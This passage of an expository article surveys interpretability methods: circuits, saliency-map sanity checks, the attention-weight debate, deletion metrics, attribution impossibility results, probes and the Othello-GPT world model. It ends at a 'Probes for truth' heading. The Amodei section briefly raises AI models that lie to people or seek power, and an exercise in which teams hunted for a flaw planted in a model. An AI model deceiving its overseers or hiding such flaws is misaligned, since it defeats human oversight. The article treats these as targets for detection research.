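# Transparency and trust through AI's internal representations: what the claims require in evidence

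## What it means to explain a model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted to improve those predictions. Engineers can inspect every one of these numbers and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the research field that looks for such explanations. Some of its methods compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Others examine the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to work out what they represent. Many researchers and several AI companies argue that examining these states can make AI systems transparent and so give people good reason to trust them. However, an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the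 network, and much of the dispute over this approach is about how to check whether an explanation is correct.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through many layers in sequence. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one (the embedding). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a shared channel. Each layer reads the token's current list, computes a result from it, and adds that result to the list. This running total, which the paper calls the residual stream, has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 96 layers. After the last layer, a final step turns the list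 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

A network's activations at a layer are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. Activations depend on the input, unlike the model's weights (also called parameters), which stay fixed after training. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a word, a fact or a plan.

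A transformer with no layers at all could only guess the next token from the present one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" and little else, because anything more needs information from earlier in the text. Attention heads do this moving of information. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, positive numbers that add up to one. It then takes a mixture of what those tokens' lists contain, in these proportions, and adds it to the present token's list. In symbols, if x_j is the list at token j, the head adds

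Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

to the list at token i. The numbers A_ij are the attention weights, and they determine where the information comes from. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads there and in what form it writes it down. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head working at the last word might fetch from "keys" the information that the subject is plural, so that the model predicts "are" and not "is".

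A layer has many heads that run in parallel, followed by a second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's list separately. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding the MLP blocks. The models they took apart had no MLP blocks and at most two layers.

### Why the raw numbers are unreadable

Nothing in the model's design makes a single number in the residual stream, say the 212th, measure something like how French the text is. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with different activations and exactly the same behaviour. Any meaning in the stream therefore has to lie in directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction that they take to stand for one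 concept.

Individual neurons, the single units inside a layer, are sometimes easier to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at a certain angle or to the heads of dogs. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. It detected whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Neurons like this make the network's connections hard to interpret, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each has 25 possible interpretations.

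In the same network, one layer contained a clean car detector, and the next layer spread the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which hints at where the mixing comes from. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so a network can store far more features than it has neurons if some interference between them is acceptable. The interference between cars and dogs is small as long as the two do not appear together. Language models are under strong pressure to store features this way. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions to carry their results.

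Explaining a model from the inside assumes that it has meaningful features to find. Olah and colleagues thought so after thousands of hours of looking at neurons, but they called the claim speculative and reported that researchers disagreed about it.

### The promise

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program, which exists only as machine instructions, without the programmer's names and comments. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the computer's memory. To understand such a program, a reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables and find out what each one holds. Olah thinks the equivalent step for networks, breaking the activations into parts a person can understand one by one, is arguably the central task.

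Olah wants the program itself because nobody can learn what a model does by trying every possible input. The number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A program's code is a finite description that covers all of them, and so are a network's weights, if someone can learn to read them. Olah does not expect this to be easier than reverse engineering a large piece of software. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes its goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

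In this literature, a circuit is a subset of a model's components said to carry out one task. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, they also set the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detection works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence for their account, but it covers only a very small part of one network.

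In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei set public goals for this research. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and employs Olah. He writes that AI systems are grown more than they are built, so even their makers do not know how they work, and that many of the risks people worry about follow from this ignorance. His main example is deception. He suggests that asking a model whether it deceives people is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on achieving this within five to ten years, and he gives Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

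Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. He also grants that a catalogue of concepts does not yet reduce any risk. He cites an exercise as evidence of practical use, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

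Olah's and Amodei's aims are related but different. A scan could flag deception reliably without anyone being able to write out the model's computation, and a correct account of a dozen circuits could leave deception undetected. Nine years earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had complained that papers blurred this kind of difference by praising models as interpretable without defining the word. He found several separate aims behind it: trust, clues about causes in the world, assurance that a model would keep working when conditions changed, useful information for a human decision-maker, and a way to check that decisions were fair.

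A model can meet one of these aims without meeting another. One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The data supported this because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively, and more of them survived. Testing the model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed the danger of using it to decide who gets treatment first, but someone who could see what it had learned would have noticed the problem.

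Lipton also separates transparency, which means some understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information supplied after the fact. Such explanations, including captions and lists of similar cases, can be useful without describing how the model reached its output. He worried that developers who optimise them to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable first define the term, and describing a method as an MRI that "fully" reveals a model's workings does not quite do that.

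### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplied the vocabulary that the field has mostly used since. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model computed to reach its output. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful.

Amodei mentions mortgage lending as a business where the law requires explanations. In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and a second program, trained on reasons loan officers wrote in the past, adds a one-sentence explanation to each decision. The model rejects an applicant named Ana, and the explanation is that her debt payments take up 46 percent of her income. Her loan officer finds this sensible because he would have written the same thing. However, the model has learned from old records to reject nearly everyone from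 Ana's postcode. It would still reject her if her debt payments fell to 20 percent of her income, but would approve her if only her postcode changed. The explanation is plausible but false, and it hides the role of her postcode, which is what Ana or a regulator would most want to know about.

The officer's approval was evidence of what he thinks good lending looks like, and could not have been evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg state the general rule that people's judgement of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. If the judges already understood the model, nobody would need the explanation, and if they don't, they can only compare it with their own idea of how the task should be done. The same objection applies to scoring explanations against reasons that people wrote, because when a model reaches its answer by a bad method, a faithful explanation has to describe that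 method.

An explanation can also help people make better decisions without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness.

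Jacovi and Goldberg's other main point is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out and will fail to match the computation on some input. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and if one were enough to reject an explanation, researchers would have to reject them all. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs, so that people can judge when it is faithful enough to use. They leave open how to measure this.

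Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is reasonable, but the bank's explanations may be quite accurate for applicants from all but one postcode, and a score averaged over all applicants would still look good. Someone searching a model for discrimination, or for the deception that worries Amodei, is looking for those exceptions, so a degree of faithfulness is useful to them only if it comes with some idea of where the explanation fails.

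### Warranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that trust involves risk. A person, such as a loan officer, trusts a model when she believes it will behave in a particular way and accepts that she will suffer if it does not. They call the expected behavior a contract and insist on stating it, because a model can deserve trust for its accuracy but not for its fairness. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract.

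Trust in a system is warranted when the system's actual reliability causes it, so the trust would fall if the reliability fell. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. She may well come to no harm, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But her trust is unwarranted, because she would go on trusting the model if someone ruined it and left the interface unchanged.

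Based on this definition, researchers could measure people's trust, make the model worse or better without telling them, and measure their trust again. In Ana's bank, they could replace the model with a coin toss. The program that writes the reasons would still produce sensible sentences, and if those sentences had convinced the officer, he would not notice the change.

On this account, looking inside a model can support warranted trust only if the user understands the model's real reasoning and that reasoning matches what she thinks good reasoning for the task would be. This requires a faithful explanation and a user who knows the subject. (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues also allow for warranted trust that comes from testing a model's behaviour alone.) A successful explanation will sometimes lower trust. The officer would have stopped relying on the model if he had learned about the postcode,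 and Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues count such warranted distrust as a proper goal of explanation. The amount of confidence a company's explanations create therefore doesn't show whether they succeed.

### Testing an explanation by changing the model's state

Asking people will not settle whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers test it on the model. In an intervention, they deliberately change an internal state to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Changing Ana's postcode on the form was the same kind of test applied to the input, and the methods below apply it to the activations.

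Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, or replaces its output with an uninformative value, for instance the average output over many inputs. If an explanation is right that the head helps with a task, ablating it should make the model worse at that task. A drop in performance shows that the model's performance depended on the head, but not what the head was doing.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One could run the bank's model on Ana's application and on a copy that differs only in postcode, then copy the activation at a single place from the second run into the first. If the refusal turns into an approval, the postcode affected the decision through that place.

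Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic's best-known demonstration was "Golden Gate Claude". Amodei recounts that the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that strongly amplifying the feature can produce the behaviour, but not that the model relies on the feature in the same way at ordinary strength.

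A random baseline is the score a method gets where there is nothing learned to find, such as in a network with random weights. Suppose a method finds a readable meaning for 80 of every 100 neurons in a trained model. If it also finds one for 75 of every 100 in the random network, most of the trained model's score reflects the method, or people's eagerness to see meaning in its output, and is weak evidence of what the model learned.

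## Heatmaps and attention weights

Heatmaps were among the first explanations that researchers compared with a random baseline. A heatmap is a copy of the input in which colour marks the parts that supposedly mattered most for the output. For image classifiers, researchers calculated the colours from gradients, and for text classifiers they often coloured each word by its attention weight. People found the heatmaps convincing, partly because the highlighted parts were often the ones they would have picked themselves. From 2018 on, several groups tested whether heatmaps describe what the network computes.

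### How a gradient heatmap works

An image classifier turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a score for every class it knows, such as "junco", a small bird. To explain a high junco score, one can ask how much it would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient answers this for all pixels at once. If S is the score and x the image, the heatmap is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

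with one number for each input value. A program runs the image through the network, picks the score of one class, and then works back from it layer by layer with the chain rule until it reaches the pixels. Usually it then drops the minus signs and draws large numbers as bright spots. Researchers call the result a saliency map.

For a simple model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which describes the model completely. For a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to one particular image, and its heatmap tends to look like noise. This led to many variants. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through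 the network, which gives much cleaner heatmaps. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer to mark whole regions, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a saliency map can explain a network only if the map changes when the network does. They drew saliency maps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Then they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, redrew the map for the same photograph, and measured how similar it was to the original. They randomized the next block of layers as well, and continued down the network in 17 steps until no learned weights were left.

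One of the similarity measures was rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Another measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the two maps patch by patch.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps looked the same for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The outline of the junco was still visible after several blocks of the network had been scrambled. The rank correlation stayed high when it ignored the signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when it included them. Both methods multiply by the image, so the bird remains visible even when the gradient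 is meaningless.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing program that marks sharp transitions without using a neural network. The two looked strikingly similar. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted can easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird, although the edge detector would have highlighted the same outline.

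In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. The loan officer in Ana's bank would have missed the switch to a coin toss for the same reason. (Researchers later applied random baselines to sparse autoencoders, a newer method for finding features in activations.)

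### Objections to the test

Some of these results may be due to the test images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A correct map of the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps therefore don't necessarily mean that the method is faulty.

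Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a correct map has to differ from a random network's map. In one task, each image combined photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed. They still agree that a map has to depend on the model, but they suspect that the test, done carefully, is too easy to help choose between methods.

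This shows that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the model in at least some cases. However, on ordinary photographs with one central object, the method produced the same maps for a trained and an untrained network, so a viewer could not use them to tell the two networks apart.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that an occlusion test gave the opposite ranking. In this test, one covers the regions that a map marks as most important and measures how far the class score falls. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient. The team found two reasons why the tests disagreed.

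One problem with the scrambling test is the similarity measure. Two maps of random noise have nothing in common, so SSIM rates them as very different, and a method that outputs only noise scores very well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of their success on the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes the related problem that some measures rated maps as different even though they looked much the same to a person.

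The other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact at first. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer in such a network, the class scores stayed similar, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. They conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but researchers should not use it to rank the methods that pass.

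That seems right, but intact lower layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps still had not changed at the last step of the original test, when no trained layers remained.

### The dispute over attention weights

For text, attention weights seemed to offer a heatmap without extra calculation, because a large weight on a word seemed to show that the word was responsible for the model's decision. The models in this dispute were mostly simpler than today's transformers. A recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers h_t for each word. A single attention layer then gave each word a weight α_t, and the model made its decision from the weighted average Σ_t α_t h_t.

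Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two things that should be true if attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as the gradient or the change in output after deleting a word, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Attention and gradients agreed only weakly. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 a perfect match, they scored about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Gradients and word deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

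In the other test, Jain and Wallace changed only the network's attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put its attention on the word "waste". The search found weights that put it on "was" instead, and the model's output was a firmly negative 0.01 in both cases. Shuffling the weights in this review typically changed the output by 0.006. They argued that if both heatmaps fit the same prediction, it is misleading to present either as the reason for it.

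There were exceptions. When a model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the answer a lot, probably because a few words were decisive. The agreement with gradients also rose, to about 0.65 for film reviews, when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately. The recurrent network probably lowered the agreement because it mixes the words together before they reach the attention layer, so the weight on "waste" applies to a list of numbers that may hold information from the whole review. Jain and Wallace did not test transformers, but these mix information between words in layer after layer, so the same worry applies.

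Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, in a network whose parts had been trained together. Overwriting the weights this way doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unreasonable to demand that an explanation be the only possible one.

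They first checked whether the models needed attention. With equal weights for every word, performance on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1). Changing the attention weights in such a model proves little, because they barely affect its performance. They also retrained the models from different random starting points and found that this alone changed the weights a good deal for some texts.

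Next they trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This worked, although the new weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. The original weights also did better on the diabetes task, but the new weights worked just as well on a task about types of anaemia.

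Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights carry real information about which words matter, but conceded that the rival networks should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Whether the weights count as an explanation therefore depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Their last experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because weights can pick out words that are useful for the task even if the original network didn't rely on those words in the way a heatmap suggests.

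*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the use of attention to get faithful importance scores for words, when saliency methods existed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a compromise in which researchers use attention patterns to form hypotheses and then ablate the heads to test them.

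### Deleting the highlighted words

A more direct test of a text heatmap is to delete the highlighted words and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, defined two scores for this. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

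comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

where x∖r is the text without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should be enough for nearly the same prediction. (Some later papers, including Kadem and Zheng's, credit these criteria to Jacovi and Goldberg. DeYoung and colleagues took the pair from a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues.)

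In an invented example, a model gives the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I loved every minute" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and a heatmap highlights "superb" and "loved". Without these words the probability drops to 0.35, and with only these words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good scores. A second heatmap highlights "acting" and "minute". Deleting them leaves 0.88 and keeping only them gives 0.52, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.38, both bad scores.

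A low comprehensiveness score can still mislead. If a heatmap highlighted only "superb", the model might stay confident after that word was removed because "loved" is still there. The score would then be low even though the model did use "superb".

DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over deletions of 1 to 50 percent of the words and compared them with scores for randomly chosen words. On film reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, attention 0.129 and gradients 0.142. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on many altered copies of the text, did best at 0.187. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037 and random words 0.034, so by this measure the attention heatmap was barely better than random words there.

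Attention matched the words that people had marked as evidence in the film reviews better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), so its heatmap was more plausible than LIME's, though less faithful. However, LIME has an advantage in the faithfulness comparison because it is built from the model's outputs on altered texts.

The main objection to these scores is that deletion creates inputs the model never saw in training. The review above becomes "The plot is thin, but the acting is and I every minute", and the model's confidence might fall partly because the sentence is broken. For the sufficiency score, the input is just "superb loved", which is even further from a normal review. Comparing with random deletions helps because they break sentences too, but losing a verb may do more damage than losing an article.

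Binder and colleagues raise the same problem for images. They covered regions with a blurred copy of the photograph to make the result less strange. Another approach, ROAR, retrains the model after each round of deletions, so that it has been trained on damaged inputs. But this tests the retrained model instead of the one the heatmap was supposed to explain.

### Impossibility theorems

Some of the trouble with heatmaps is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. (In this literature "feature" means a part of the input, such as a pixel or an income, and not a direction in activation space.) Their results cover every method with two properties that people had considered strengths. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference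 between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)].

A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the score it would have got alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction.

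Suppose Ana's bank used a model that added up separate contributions from income, debt and other factors. Income contributes 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 at Ana's level, so any complete and linear method gives her income a score of 0.4. In one version of the model, the contribution rises steadily with income, so earning more would help her. In another, it peaks at 0.8 just below her income and is falling by the time it reaches 0.6 at her level, so earning a little more would hurt her. Her income gets the same score in both versions, so nobody could use that score to advise her on whether earning more would help.

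Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neural networks of reasonable size can bend in this way, and that there are infinitely many such pairs of models. Someone who sees only the scores is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model responds to that input at all. As a practical example, they cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but such scores don't justify that conclusion.

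Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not confined to specially constructed models. They allow exceptions, such as linear models, or questions about extremely small changes, which the plain gradient answers correctly. Otherwise they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on changed inputs. For Ana, the bank could enter a series of higher incomes and see whether the model's decision changes. This advice is hard to dispute, but it explains her case without looking inside the model.

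*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a result about inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as a person's postcode and the distance to their nearest branch. Two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs from such a pair. A ranking of the inputs by importance is unstable if it is faithful to each model, because it has to change from one to the other. If the ranking stays the same, it is wrong about at least one model, and if it leaves the two inputs unordered, it is incomplete. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The result is mainly a problem for people who want an explanation to hold after retraining, because a ranking can still be faithful to one fixed model.

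Despite the two theorems, researchers can still test a particular heatmap on a particular network, and they still use the scrambling test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a transformer that classifies images and is designed to show how much each patch of the image contributes. Randomising the weights changed HiT's maps considerably, so it passed. On Binder and colleagues' view, this means that the maps depend on what the network learned, but it doesn't establish how accurately they describe it.

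## Probes that detect concepts in activations

A heatmap marks parts of the input, so it cannot show that a model has worked out something the input never states. Ana's application form does not ask for her age, for example, but the bank's model might infer it from her job history and treat older applicants worse. To look for this, the bank could run the model on 10,000 old applications from people whose age it knows, and save the activation h at one layer each time. It labels each activation "over 60" or "60 or under" and uses 8,000 of them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

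p(over 60) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. Since w is a direction in activation space, a linear probe also tests whether the property lies along a direction. (Such probes have since beaten sparse autoencoders at some detection tasks.) Finally, the bank tries the probe on the 2,000 applications it held back.

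Even if the probe gets 95 percent of them right, the model may not represent age. If 90 percent of applicants are 60 or under, a probe that ignored the activations could be right 90 percent of the time. The activations also still contain much of the form, perhaps including the year of Ana's first job, and the probe may have learned to calculate her age from that even if the model never does.

### Control tasks

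*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a probe could be learning by itself. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they created a control task with the same labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels from text, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the label.

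Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

non-linear probe: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the non-linear one, a small network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, did almost as well on the control task's nonsense labels. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real task but cut accuracy on the control task to 80.6 percent. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual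 words.

Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), despite objections to how they work. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task unlike real language and rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the two. It seems best to treat low selectivity as a warning without reading much into the exact number.

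### Information that the model does not use

Even a perfectly selective probe for age would not show that the bank's model uses age in its decisions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point about refusals in *Position*, which ranks interpretability claims by the evidence they need. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents or computes it.

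To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They worked with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for the property and then flattened the activations along the direction it had found. For a single direction w, this means replacing h with

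h − (w·h / w·w) w,

after which w·h is zero for every input. Usually another probe can still find the property along some other direction, so they repeated the procedure until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label, give or take a point.

Removing any direction damages the activations, whatever that direction represents, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's last layer predicted about 94 percent of words correctly, with the words visible to the model. All figures in the table are percentages.

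| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT clearly relied on part of speech. In a related experiment that hid the words, removing part-of-speech information turned predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" into "rotate", "say" and "final". Information about where a phrase starts was also easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 directions and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically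 no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it mattered, though six is a small sample.

BERT may use information about phrase boundaries before its last layer, since removing that information from the middle layers reduced accuracy when the words were hidden. The method removes only what linear probes can find, and it can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. Elazar and colleagues therefore advise caution about causal conclusions, including their own.

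### A board game inside a network

The most convincing case of a probe finding something that a model both represents and uses comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the rules or any description of the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened on square C5 did almost as well when tested on all games, including those.

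Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, a non-linear probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent on a network with random weights. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent.

They then edited the board inside the model. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on square E6 and the researchers want a black one. They leave the probe alone and adjust the activation x in small steps,

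x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α is the step size and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they want. They repeat this at the later layers, because these would otherwise restore some of the old board from activations that nobody edited. If the model chooses its moves by consulting this board, its predictions should now be the legal moves for the edited position.

In nearly all of 1,000 test cases, editing the activations changed the model's predictions to fit the edited board. Li and colleagues counted as errors any illegal moves among the top predictions and any legal moves missing from them. Judged against the edited board, the original predictions had an average of 2.68 errors, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Disturbing the activations at random would also have changed the predictions,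 but it would have been very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that the rules allow on these boards.

The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. A disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, so the direction for black and white reverses with every move, which a linear probe cannot correct for. The new labels also made it simpler to edit the board, since adding the "mine" direction to the activations flipped a disc and left an average of 0.10 errors. When a probe fails to find a concept, the reason may therefore be only that the researcher tested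 for the wrong one.

Othello-GPT's internal board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect it also uses simpler shortcuts when the board is nearly full, although editing the internal board still worked in end games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found the board layout in seven other language models trained on the game.

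### Probes for truth

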